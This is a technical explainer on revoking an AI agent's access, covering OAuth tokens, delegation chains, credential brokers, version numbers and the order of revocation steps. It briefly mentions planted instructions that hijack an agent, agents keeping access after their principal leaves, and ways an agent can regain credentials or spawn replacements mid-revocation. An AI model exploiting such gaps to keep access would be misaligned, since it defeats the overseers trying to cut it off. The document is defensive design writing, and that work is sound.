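# Revoking an AI agent's access, all at once and when the person it acts for loses access

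## What does an AI agent hold, and what does revoking it mean?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on other systems, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database, placing an order or passing part of a job to another agent. It acts with the authority of a person or organisation, called its principal. Revocation is the withdrawal of that authority. This usually takes several steps, because an agent tends to collect permissions from several services, and each service keeps its own record of them and has its own way of cancelling them.

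*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "authority" for everything a principal may access or bring about and "permission" for one specific operation that a policy allows. A "grant" passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an "approval" is a person's explicit consent to a sensitive step. The grant matters most for revocation because it is the recorded decision that the agent may do something, and systems use it to issue credentials (the tokens, keys and certificates the agent presents to get in). Destroying a credential can leave the grant in place, and systems can then issue new credentials from it.

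### The parties to a request

AI agents usually get access through OAuth, a family of standards that let an application act for a user without holding the user's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the core standard, describes the earlier practice, in which applications stored the password itself. A user could then cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too.

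OAuth divides the work among separate roles. The principal owns the data or has the right to give access to it. The agent is a client, OAuth's term for an application that makes requests on the principal's behalf. An authorization server issues tokens to the agent and can refuse to issue more. The service that holds the data is an enforcement point because it allows or refuses each request. A gateway in front of the service can do the same job. OAuth doesn't specify how the person proves who they are. In a company, an identity provider usually does this, using the accounts it holds for the organisation to sign people in to other services.

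Suppose Dana, a sales analyst, wants her agent to search her mail. The agent sends her browser to the mail provider's authorization server, where she signs in through her company's identity provider and approves the agent's request to read her messages. The authorization server records the grant and returns a temporary code, which the agent exchanges for two credentials, an access token and a refresh token. The access token is valid for an hour, and the agent sends it to the mail service with every request. The refresh token lasts longer, and the agent sends it only to the authorization server. After an hour, the mail service rejects the access token, and the agent uses the refresh token to get a new one from the authorization server without Dana seeing any of this.

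Dana consents once, and the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways she never pictured. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the token as the owner's authority on loan. Hardt and colleagues explain that in OAuth, the authorization server evaluates access policy when it creates an access token, so the service only has to validate the token on each call. Withdrawing Dana's consent therefore takes effect when the agent next asks for a token. Whether it takes effect sooner depends on the kind of token the agent already has.

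### Tokens that a service checks itself and tokens that it looks up

A self-contained token contains whom it concerns, what it permits, when it expires, and a signature from the authorization server. The mail service can verify all of this without contacting that server. A reference token is a string that the service can't interpret without asking the authorization server about it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised that lookup. The service sends the token, and the reply includes an "active" field that is either true or false. For a revoked token it is false, normally with no reason given.

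*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) explains how the type of token affects revocation. With a reference token, the authorization server can end access at the next lookup. With a self-contained token, it needs an extra channel to the service, which the standard does not define, or it must wait for the token to expire. The difference is smaller in practice because Richer's standard lets a service cache lookup results. A service that has cached "active: true" keeps admitting the agent until the cached entry expires, even if the token has been revoked.

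### Whose name is on the token

Tokens also differ in whom they identify. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard for trading one token for another, separate delegation from impersonation. Under impersonation, the agent is indistinguishable from Dana as far as the receiving service is concerned. Under delegation the agent keeps an identity of its own, and the token records both parties: Dana as the subject, and the agent in a field called "act", for actor. If Dana's agent passes work to a research agent, the fields nest, with the current actor outermost:

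```
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "dana-agent" }
  }
}
```

With a delegated token, the customer database can refuse Dana's agent and still admit Dana. An impersonating token identifies only Dana, so the database can't block the agent separately, and its logs won't show which of the two made a query. The authorization server may still have a record of which application obtained the token and can cancel it there.

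But impersonation is common. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users and argues for explicit delegation instead. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, partly blames OAuth, because using it for agents without modification leads either to an agent replaying the user's token or to broad, static API keys.

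Even with a well-formed delegated token, Jones and colleagues tell services to base their decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors in the chain as information. In the token above, "dana-agent", which brought in the research agent, is an earlier actor. A database that follows the standard would therefore not refuse the research agent just because someone had shut down dana-agent. There is also no settled way to record these chains. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal to the internet standards body, McGuinness (2026) observes that existing specifications supply the "act" field but no consistent profile for using it across token types. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace the authority back to the person at its start.

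### What Dana's agent holds

After a few months of use, Dana's agent has the following:

- a refresh token for her mail and another for the customer database, each under its own grant;
- one-hour access tokens obtained with them;
- an API key in a configuration file, for a tool that runs on her own machine;
- a nightly job that queries the customer database and drafts a summary;
- a research sub-agent, to which it has passed some of Dana's access to the customer database.

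Her colleague Lee has independently authorised the same research sub-agent for Lee's own work.

The agent has an API key because of how local tools commonly get their credentials. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools and data. MCP's authorization rules apply to connections over the web. For a tool that runs locally and exchanges text directly with the agent, the specification recommends taking credentials from the tool's environment instead of using OAuth. Such a key doesn't require an authorization server, and Dana may never have seen a consent screen for it.

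It is harder to tell from the outside what the sub-agent holds. If it obtained its token by exchange, the authorization server may also have given it a refresh token, which Jones and colleagues allow for cases where the sub-agent must reach a service after the original credential has stopped working. This is useful if Dana closes her laptop in the middle of a long search, but it also means that the sub-agent's access can outlast the access it came from.

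### Five acts that go by the name of revocation

If Dana's manager asks the IT department to "revoke the agent", the request could mean any of five things.

The narrowest kind of revocation is cancelling a credential, as when the agent's software asks the mail provider to cancel its refresh token. Lodderstedt and colleagues require servers that implement their standard to support this for refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. They let each server decide whether to cancel related tokens and the underlying grant too. The *Revoke Token* page from Resend, an email-sending service, states that revoking a refresh token ends the whole grant and that clients cannot revoke access tokens individually. Ping Identity's */oauth2/token/revoke* page describes a similar rule and warns that tokens under different grants must be revoked separately. In Dana's case, cancelling the mail token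 leaves the agent's access to the customer database in place. A success reply from the server is also weak evidence that the right token was cancelled. Under the standard, the server returns the same success code for a token it has just cancelled and for one that was already invalid, so a request that names an old, invalid token succeeds while the current one keeps working.

Dana can also withdraw the grant itself by opening the customer database's settings and removing the agent from the list of connected applications. The authorization server then issues no more tokens under that grant, though a self-contained access token can still work for what is left of its hour. The mail grant remains in force, and so does the API key, which never depended on either grant. Whether the research sub-agent still has access to Dana's customer records depends on the system, and an operator has to know that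 system's rule to tell. Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. A server may pass a revocation along, but the standard does not make this a general property of exchanges. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a paper on authorization state in language agents, cites HashiCorp's Vault, a store for secrets, as a system with an explicit rule. Revoking a parent token in Vault normally revokes its children as well, though Vault also has "orphan" tokens, which have no parent.

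The IT department can disable Dana's account at the identity provider, which also locks out Dana, or it can disable the agent's own identity, if the agent has one. South argues that when an agent is under suspicion, revoking its current credentials is not enough, and the organisation should delete the agent's identity and send that deletion to every connected system. The proposed way to do this is an extension of SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across services. The extension was still experimental when South wrote. Whichever identity is disabled, a service that neither checks with the identity provider nor receives the deletion message, most likely the tool behind the API key, will continue to give the agent access.

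Removing a delegation is easiest to see on a delegation graph, a diagram with an arrow for each grant of authority. One arrow runs from Dana to her agent, another from her agent to the research sub-agent, and a third from Lee to the sub-agent. Deleting the arrow between the two agents should end the sub-agent's use of Dana's authority. Lee's arrow should remain, so the sub-agent should keep running. Dana's own agent keeps everything on its list. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can survive the loss of access to its source, so the sub-agent could still have customer records it has already copied into its notes.

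Stopping work under way, which is what most people have in mind when they reach for a stop button, removes no access. After Dana's agent halts, every credential remains valid, and the nightly job starts again at its usual hour. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that cancellation is cooperative both in MCP and in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. An acknowledgement shows that the other side accepted or attempted the cancellation, but the underlying work may still finish.

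Revoking credentials also does not necessarily stop work. Zhu and Wang construct a case very close to Dana and Lee's, in which two separate sources of authority support one remote worker. Under one of them, a task places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the token that started the task, and watches the local process exit. All three observations are accurate, but the queue had already accepted the message, so the worker can still turn the reservation into a real transaction. This constructed counterexample does not show how often such things happen, but it does show that a count of revoked tokens cannot prove that the work has ended.

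### Two design goals

None of the five acts clears Dana's list by itself, and a person working through them by hand has to know about every item. The first design goal is therefore a single action that removes everything the agent holds. The case for it is clearest when the agent itself is the problem, for example because an attacker has planted instructions in a message it read. Dana has done nothing wrong and keeps her own access, but her agent should lose its tokens, its key, its nightly job and whatever it has passed on, without anyone searching through settings pages.

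The other goal is for an agent's access to follow its principal's. If Dana moves to a team that doesn't need the customer database, or leaves the company, her agent should lose the same access she does, even if it is working perfectly. This should happen without anyone having to remember that the agent exists. SC Media, a security trade publication, suggests that buyers of agent software ask whether an organisation can revoke one user's access and immediately end every action that any agent is taking for that user. The article doesn't report how well products do this.

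Official guidance is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, NIST asked the public how to revoke agents' keys, how to handle authority that an agent uses on someone's behalf, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference session by one of its co-authors, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

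Because the research sub-agent also works for Lee, neither goal amounts to deleting everything in reach. Shutting down the sub-agent because Dana has left also destroys access that Lee granted and still needs, which is over-revocation. Leaving it running with a token derived from Dana's is under-revocation, which is harder to notice because the sub-agent still has a good reason to run for Lee.

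## Why should an agent's access change when its principal's access changes?

An agent's access should change with its principal's because the agent's authority derives from the principal. Dana's agent may read a customer record because Dana may read it and has allowed the agent to do so for her. If either stops being true, the agent no longer has a reason for access. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property and agency in the age of AI agents, sets both conditions for software that acts inside a user's account. The account holder must still authorise the software, and it may do no more than the account holder's existing rights allow.

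A person can't pass on access she no longer has. If Dana moves to a team that doesn't use the customer database, she can no longer give anyone access to it. If the access she gave her agent earlier still works, the agent has access that she couldn't give it today. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that agents likewise cannot delegate beyond their current authority, and that a service should check every privileged action against that authority, especially after a delay or a handoff.

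This step treats the grant as a loan rather than a permanent transfer. After a permanent transfer such as a house sale, the buyer keeps the house whatever later happens to the seller. *Delegation Rights* makes a similar distinction, warning that delegation without effective revocation would begin to resemble a transfer of the account. Dana could not make such a transfer, because the database belongs to her employer, which let her use it for her job.

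In practice, an agent with leftover access also gives its old principal, or an attacker, a way back in. *The new JML gap* by Babu (JML stands for "joiner, mover, leaver") describes an engineer who was laid off on a Friday. By Monday the company had disabled the engineer's account and wiped the work laptop. That afternoon the engineer opened an agent application on a personal laptop, and it reconnected to the company's GitHub, Google Drive and Jira. The application sent its stored refresh tokens straight to each service, so the requests never passed through the company's identity provider. Babu writes for SecureAuth, which sells a product for this problem, and the post neither names the customer nor shows any logs. The example illustrates how access can survive a departure, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

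Leftover access is a problem even if nobody abuses it, because the agent has also lost its supervisor. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper, describes agents that pay their own running costs from a cryptocurrency wallet. When the owner dies, the agent keeps running on the wallet's funds, but nobody is left to notice or correct drift in its behaviour.

### The snapshot rule and the current rule

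Under the snapshot rule, an agent keeps what it received on the day of the grant until the grant expires or someone withdraws it. Under the current rule, its permissions at any time *t* are

P(t) = G ∩ U(t) ∩ C

G is what Dana delegated, U(t) is what Dana may do at time *t*, and C is the agent's ceiling, the most the organisation allows it to do, whoever it works for. The symbol ∩ means intersection, which includes only what is in all three sets. The snapshot rule uses the same formula, but with U(t) fixed at its value on the day of the grant.

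Some commercial systems already work this way. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of an application that has permission to read files for a user called Alice. It can open a file in Alice's drive, but its request for a file in someone else's drive fails because Alice has no right to that file. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls the overlap between the application's permissions and the user's the "effective permission". Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity service for agents, adds a ceiling by barring agents from powerful roles such as Global Administrator and blocking some permissions even if an administrator wants to consent to them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), access rights last only as long as the agent maintains the required measures of trust, so that ceiling could drop after an incident.

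Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, formalise the current rule. In their model, an agent may view a document only if a chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person who may view that document at the moment of the check. The agent must also have an active session in the part of the organisation that the document belongs to. They prove that every agent access in the model traces back to such a person, so the agent loses access when the last such person does.

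They also measured how much time the extra checking adds, using synthetic models of Google Drive and Slack with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships. In the largest Drive model, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds with the agent rules and 5.3 without them. The average time more than doubled because a few checks were much slower. These figures come from generated data on a single computer. They suggest that the check itself is fast enough to be practical, but they don't include the time it takes for the record of Dana's transfer to reach the system that does the checking.

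Suppose Dana has delegated three things to her agent: searching her mail, reading customer records and editing them. Her company's ceiling forbids agents from editing customer records. On the first day, both rules let the agent search mail and read records, but they give different results once Dana's position changes.

| What happens to Dana | Agent's access under the snapshot rule | Agent's access under the current rule |
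|---|---|---|
| She moves to marketing, loses the customer database and gains the campaign budget | Mail and customer records | Mail only |
| The company suspends her for two weeks | Mail and customer records | Nothing until she returns, then as before |
| She leaves the company | Mail and customer records, until the grant ends | Nothing |

After Dana moves to marketing, the agent does not get access to the campaign budget, because she never delegated it. If she had delegated "every document I can open", the agent would gain access to marketing's files on the same day she did, without anyone having decided that it should. The current rule removes stale access, but it does little about a grant that was too broad from the start.

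The formula gives the same answer for a suspension and a departure, since U(t) is empty in both cases, but the grant G should be treated differently in each. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026), a theoretical model without measurements, separates the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use. The usable part can shrink to nothing while the agent's credentials remain valid, and it can recover later, though never beyond the original grant. This suits a suspension, because when Dana returns, her agent can resume without asking for her consent again.

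Keeping a grant on record after the person who gave it has left is risky. If the company rehires Dana a year later and reactivates her account, the grant could take effect again for an agent that everyone has forgotten. *ResidualAuth* models both keeping a grant after its giver loses authority, in which case it may take effect again, and deleting it. An organisation can reasonably keep grants through a suspension and delete them at a departure. If it suspended Dana because someone had stolen her account, it should review the grants before restoring anything, since the thief may have made some of them.

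The snapshot rule needs no lookup of the principal's current rights, keeps working when the identity provider is down, and never removes a task's permissions halfway through. The current rule is more fragile. Khan and Syed's approach denies a request by default when required information is missing or out of date, so an outage in the system that supplies this information could stop every agent that depends on that system.

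The choice of rule hardly matters for a ten-minute job, but it matters a good deal over weeks because of what *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls "authorization decay": a call that was valid as the first step of a task may no longer be valid as the fiftieth. According to the same paper, asking people to reauthorise too often wears them out and leads them to approve broad, lasting grants. The current rule mostly avoids this, since a service can look up Dana's permissions without asking Dana.

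### Whose authority the agent uses

The current rule is easiest to apply to an agent that acts for one person with that person's permissions. Dana's agent is one of these, and so is the scheduling agent in Microsoft's example, which can manage Alice's calendar and nobody else's.

Other agents, such as those that watch network logs or run scheduled maintenance, use permissions that an administrator gave directly to them. Dana may have set up such an agent, but its access doesn't depend on her permissions, so her departure is no reason to reduce it. Her departure does leave the agent without anyone accountable for it. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, argues that every agent should have a bounded mandate and a named sponsor, a person in the business who accepts the risk, and that revocation should depend on both. The organisation then has to choose how long an agent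 may run without a sponsor.

Confusing these two arrangements can leave an agent with access it should lose or take away access it should keep. Babu's engineer is an example of the first problem, in which borrowed authority outlasts its source. The second can occur when an independent agent is given an ordinary employee account. Microsoft warns that governance processes designed for people can then remove the agent's access incorrectly.

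Some agents use a person's access at some times and their own at others. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the person who builds an agent can choose, for each connected application, whether users sign in with their own accounts or the agent uses a shared connection. Whose access the agent uses can also depend on where someone uses it. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent in ChatGPT can use the person's own connection where the application supports it, but in Slack it generally uses a shared one because Slack can't pause the run for a sign-in.

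For such an agent, the organisation has to apply the rule to each request separately. Otherwise Dana could lose access to the customer database and still get answers from it by asking the agent in Slack, which would use the shared connection. Sometimes an organisation wants an agent to do things its users can't, such as resetting a locked account for them. It should choose those tasks deliberately, rather than let the agent fall back on its own permissions whenever a user's are insufficient.

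An agent's access is hardest to match to its principal's when the agent serves a group. South describes a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent has the CFO's permissions, so it can disclose salaries to the channel, where most people aren't allowed to see them. OAuth is designed for requests with one person behind them, and South found no widely used protocol for shared agents. Notion's *Custom Agents security features* tells customers that people might use an agent to reach information they couldn't open themselves.

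An organisation could limit the agent to what all members of the channel are allowed to see, but then adding one intern with few permissions could remove most of its usefulness. It could use the permissions of whoever asks, but everyone else in the channel will see the answer. Or it could give the agent its own permissions, chosen with the whole channel in mind. The formula can't determine which option to use, because it takes a single U(t) and each member of the channel has their own.

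A similar problem arises when several people delegate to one agent, as Dana and Lee do with the research sub-agent. Ibrahim and Li's rule is satisfied if at least one of those people still has access, whereas Khan and Syed tie each request to the chain of grants that authorizes it.

### When the work has to go on

The current rule stops some work that matters to people other than Dana. If the sales team reads her agent's nightly summary at its morning meeting and she leaves on a Friday, the team has no summary on Monday. South describes an agent that spends days or weeks onboarding a new employee by arranging hardware, creating an HR identity and enrolling the person in benefits. Tokens that depend on the session of whoever started the onboarding won't last that long. South therefore wants the agent to have a durable identity, separate from that of whoever started the onboarding, and warns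 against "tightly coupling agent management to the workflow of a single user".

That warning concerns how an organisation creates and retires an agent and how ownership passes from one person to another, so it doesn't contradict the current rule. The same list of practices includes keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output. A company can do both by keeping the agent's record separate from Dana's account while ending the permissions the agent borrowed from her. However, South calls the agent's durable identity a high-value target, because an attacker who takes it over can act across several systems for a long time.

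An agent that stops working when a person loses access often shouldn't have been relying on that person's access. Microsoft calls delegated access "usually a poor choice" for automation that must run without a signed-in user, and suggests giving the application its own access. The nightly summary is the sales team's process, and it ran on Dana's permissions only because Dana set it up.

Where the work did depend on Dana, the usual reply to the continuity objection is that a new accountable person should make a fresh grant. If Lee takes over, Lee decides what to delegate, and the agent can do only what that new grant, Lee's current access and the ceiling all allow. Copying Dana's old grant to a successor is not equivalent, because the same words can cover different things. If she had delegated "every document I can open" and her manager inherits the agent, the grant would cover the manager's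 documents, perhaps including staff appraisals.

Organisations can easily skip this decision. When an agent's sponsor leaves, Microsoft's system automatically transfers sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* explains that nobody is alerted unless the organisation sets up additional workflows. The agent keeps its permissions, and the manager doesn't know they are now responsible for it. The workflows can email the manager and any co-sponsors, which makes a review possible but doesn't require one. Microsoft also lets administrators reassign shared agents built in Copilot Studio. The new owner can edit or delete the agent, but the change of owner doesn't by itself settle what the agent should have access to.

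Access with an end date is closer to a fresh grant. In Microsoft's system, an agent can receive a bundle of permissions that expires on a set day. The sponsor is notified beforehand and can request an extension, which may need approval again. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access.

A fresh grant therefore answers the continuity objection when the departure is planned and the successor has the necessary access. Lee can approve the summary during Dana's last week, and the team never misses one. After a sudden dismissal, there will be a gap. Leaving the old access on to cover that gap would reopen the way back in that the rule is meant to close. A process that must run without interruption should have its own authority from the beginning, or a second grant that doesn't depend on the first. *ResidualAuth* gives the example of a scheduled export, which may still run after one grant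 ends if an independent grant supports it.

The reply works less well for temporary suspensions. Suppose the company suspends Dana for two days while her agent is in the third week of a research task. Deleting her grant and everything under it could destroy work that she would be free to continue after the suspension. Lee could issue a new grant, but would have to take responsibility for a half-finished task whose notes may contain records that Lee isn't allowed to see. Pausing is better because it removes all of the agent's permissions but keeps the grant and the saved state of the task.

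A pause still has drawbacks. A supplier's offer may lapse in those two days. A token may also expire in the middle of the task, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that reauthorising the agent does not reconstruct what the task was for. Someone has to check that the work still makes sense before it resumes.

When an agent serves a group, a new grant establishes who is responsible for it, but not whose permissions should limit it. If the CFO leaves and a new CFO approves the channel's agent, the agent can still post salaries where everyone in the channel will read them. The company has to prevent this separately, by giving the agent narrow permissions of its own or by checking who will see each answer. South suggests that attribute-based access control, which bases decisions on facts about the user, the resource and the circumstances, could support such a check,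 but expects any implementation to be complicated.

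## How can one action remove everything an agent holds?

One action can remove everything an agent holds only if someone has already given those permissions a common point of control. Nothing yet connects the items Dana's agent holds. A designer can connect them by making every grant depend on one identity, keeping a register of the grants, putting a broker between the agent and the services, or giving every grant a version number.

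### One identity that every grant depends on

If an agent can get tokens only by signing in with its own identity, an administrator can stop it from getting more by disabling that identity. Microsoft's Entra also lets an administrator do this for all the agents whose identities an organisation created from the same template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), only the blueprint has a credential. The agent's software uses it to get a token for the blueprint's local representative in the organisation, then exchanges that token for one that works for the agent. A blueprint can have up to 250 agents in each organisation that installs it, and disabling the blueprint stops the software from getting the first token for any of them.

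Datadog presents this structure as a danger because an attacker who adds a credential to a blueprint can act as every agent made from it, including agents in other companies. The structure is also useful for revoking access, because disabling the blueprint disables every agent made from it.

The switch works only where services require that identity, so the API key on Dana's machine keeps working. Access tokens that the agent already has may also keep working after the command is issued.

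### A register of grants

A register lists each grant an agent holds, with its issuer, its principal and the way to cancel it. One command then sends a cancellation request to every issuer on the list. This suits an organisation whose agents already use many outside services, because those services don't have to change anything.

The program that runs the command needs the right to cancel the agent's credentials at every issuer, which can be hard to arrange. Under the OAuth revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the authorization server checks that the token belongs to the client making the request. A security team's program therefore can't cancel the agent's tokens through this standard unless it has a copy of each token and can authenticate as the agent. Otherwise it has to use each provider's administrative interface, where one exists. A register that keeps copies of live tokens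 also becomes a target for thieves.

Some issuers will fail to respond. Lodderstedt and colleagues tell a client that receives a "service unavailable" reply to assume the token still exists and try again later. The command must therefore keep a list of unfinished cancellations and continue retrying them. Babu, in *The agentic identity broker pattern*, objects that revocation time under this approach varies across vendors, and that a few are very slow. The command also can't cancel a credential that nobody entered in the register.

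### A broker that keeps the credentials

A broker holds the refresh tokens and API keys, and the agent never receives them. In Babu's version, the agent sends the broker a ticket that lasts a few minutes and covers one call. The broker checks with the identity provider that the user is still active, applies its own policy to the request, and then calls the outside service with the stored token. An administrator cuts the agent off by telling the broker to refuse the agent's tickets. The outside service doesn't need to cancel anything or be told about the decision. Babu promises revocation in milliseconds, but gives no measurements and writes for a company that sells such a broker.

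The idea comes from work on operating systems. In *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) studied systems in which a program gains access through "capabilities", unforgeable references that name an object and permit its use. Programs could copy capabilities freely, so a program that had given one away could not take it back. A known solution was a "caretaker", a separate program that kept the real capability and used it on request. Redell saw drawbacks in this, because every access required an extra call and the receiving program had to address a caretaker instead of the object it wanted.

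Redell's alternative was revocable indirection. The giver stores the real capability in a small piece of memory, called a link, and hands out only a pointer to that link. The operating system follows the pointer whenever the receiver uses it but never reveals the capability behind it. The giver can later weaken the capability in the link, or destroy the link to end the access. A receiver can pass access on by adding another link. The system then allows only what every link in the chain permits, so each giver can withdraw what it gave. Redell listed as drawbacks the great many tiny pieces of memory, the need to follow a chain at each access, and possible loops in the chain.

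Dana's agent holds a ticket instead of her mail token, so it is in the same position as Redell's receiver. Several recent agent designs work this way. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security architecture for healthcare in which a small proxy runs beside each agent and adds the key to outgoing requests. Its designers had audited their own agents and found credentials in startup scripts and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. An attacker who takes over an agent can't steal the keys but can still send requests through the proxy, which limits their rate, size and destination. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a test of a similar vault, in which agent code completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable credential. The researchers tested their own product in their own account, so the result shows only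 that the separation can work in one configuration.

A broker controls only what passes through it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway with three defences against bypass. A command-line tool scans the agent's configuration for built-in shell, file or web tools that duplicate the gateway's. A locked-down network makes the gateway the agent's only way out. Finally, the secrets stay on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it has no credentials to use. If Dana's local tool still reads its key from a file, the broker can't stop it. The broker also concentrates risk, because an outage stops every agent behind it and a break-in exposes all the credentials.

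### A version number

Redell also described a blunter method, in which the owner of an object could change the object's internal identifier. This made every existing capability for the object useless without the owner having to find them, and the owner received one new capability.

Version numbers for grants do the same job. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each pairing of a principal with an agent has a number called an epoch, which goes up by one whenever the agent's effective authority changes. A request carries the epoch ε under which the agent obtained authorization, and the enforcement point compares it with the current epoch E(t):

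if ε ≠ E(t), deny the request

Suppose Dana's agent has forty credentials, all from epoch 7. Raising the epoch to 8 invalidates all forty, including any that people have forgotten. Lee's grant survives because Lee has a separate epoch with the research sub-agent. However, any change in authority raises the epoch, so even a small adjustment to Dana's permissions forces her agent to obtain fresh authorization. A matching epoch also isn't enough to admit a request. For example, a person's approval of one sensitive step may have lapsed while the epoch stayed the same, so the design requires separate version checks for such conditions.

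Every enforcement point needs the current version number and has to check it. Dana's company can add that check to its own gateway but not to an outside mail provider. This is a reason to combine the version number with a broker, as *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) does for software that changes cloud infrastructure. Its broker checks the version number (the "revocation epoch") before each change, and agents hold no standing credentials to make changes themselves. The design depends on the broker being the only route to the infrastructure, since an agent with direct access could bypass the check.

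| Design | What the action does to Dana's agent | What the agent may keep |
|---|---|---|
| One identity | Ends its supply of new tokens, if both providers rely on that identity | The API key and its current access tokens |
| Register | Cancels the refresh tokens, the key and the nightly job one by one | Anything missing from the register, or held at a provider that didn't respond |
| Broker | Refuses its next request for mail or customer records | The API key, if the local tool bypasses the broker |
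| Version number | Invalidates all its old grants wherever services check the number | Access to services that don't check |

### The order of steps

Whichever design an organisation uses, the command usually has to do several things, and their order matters. A safe sequence closes off the sources of new access before it removes the old access:

```
remove_all(agent):
    block new tokens, consents, delegations and sub-agents
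    cancel refresh tokens
    cancel access tokens, where the service allows it
    end sessions, delete API keys, remove scheduled jobs
    stop the running process and prevent a restart
    report every step that failed
```

Suppose an operator works through this list from the bottom up. The operator first stops the process, but a supervising program restarts it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA's OpenShell, a runtime for agents. When someone restarts an agent's sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs, OpenShell gives the agent new credentials and the old ones stop working. Deleting the sandbox keeps the agent from getting new credentials, because the frozen agent can't resume.

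Next the operator deletes the API key and cancels the access tokens, but the agent uses its refresh token to get another access token. This can happen because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues explain, a server that cancels an access token does not have to cancel the refresh token too. They say that a server that cancels a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens under the same grant, if it can cancel access tokens.

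The operator then cancels the refresh tokens. The agent's software detects the lost connection and prompts Dana to approve it again, which she does because the request looks routine. By the time the operator blocks new tokens, the agent has another access token that no remaining step will cancel, so it still has access after the operator has completed every step on the list.

A similar problem affects agents that can create other agents. According to Microsoft, every blueprint's local representative has permission to create agent identities, and administrators can't withdraw that permission without disabling or removing the representative itself. If an administrator disables a compromised agent but leaves its blueprint running, the blueprint can still be used to create a replacement.

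Zhu and Wang also start by blocking new issuance, and then place a block at each provider. They tested both parts in a small set of simulated shutdowns. When they stopped only issuance, an operation the agent had already scheduled still went through. In the two runs that added a block at the provider, the provider refused the operation.

The drawback of the safe order is that the agent keeps running until the end. If it is deleting files, an operator will reasonably halt it at once. The operator should still carry out the whole sequence, including the final stop, because the process may have restarted.

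### Standard requests for revocation

A common standard would let one command work with many issuers without custom code for each. One published standard and two lapsed proposals define requests that differ in what the caller has to name. In simplified form:

```
OAuth Token Revocation (2013)
POST /revoke
token=45ghiukldjahdnhzdauz

Global Token Revocation (draft, February 2026)
POST /global-token-revocation
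{ "sub_id": { "format": "email", "email": "dana@example.com" } }

Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation (draft, April 2026)
POST /agent/revoke
{ "agent_id": "dana-agent",
  "reason": { "code": "SECURITY_INCIDENT",
              "description": "Unusual requests" },
  "cascade_depth": -1 }
```

OAuth Token Revocation defines a request that identifies one token to revoke. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed it for applications to clean up their tokens when a user logs out or uninstalls them, and they state that it isn't in general a countermeasure against token theft and abuse. The application sends the request itself, so the method is poorly suited to cases where the application is the agent under suspicion. Removing all the access Dana's agent holds would also take at least one request to each provider.

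In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposed a request that an outside system, such as a company's identity provider or a security monitoring tool, can send to an authorization server to revoke a named user's tokens. The server must revoke all of that user's active refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues any new tokens. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, though Parecki accepts that this may not be technically feasible.

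If the server accepts the request, it replies with the code 204, which means that revocation has begun. Some tokens may still work when the reply arrives. The draft adds an optional notice for callers who need to know when revocation has finished. The server sends this "session revoked" event once it has revoked all the user's tokens and enforced the new sign-in. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) points out that the notice covers only the server that issued the tokens. The server can send it without confirmation from the gateways that admit the agent's requests, and a gateway that was never told of the revocation can go on admitting them.

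A revocation request that names a user can revoke too much or too little when the target is an agent. If Dana's agent is misbehaving, a request that names Dana also logs her out of all her devices and cancels her other applications' tokens. If the agent has its own account, the request might not affect the agent at all. Each request also covers only one authorization server, so the company has to send separate requests to the mail and database providers, and both must support them. The server isn't required to delete the record of Dana's consent, so the agent may be able to get new tokens under the old grant once she signs in again.

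Parecki's proposal also expired in August 2026. Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, expire after six months unless someone renews them. The IETF's records list his as an individual submission with no formal standing.

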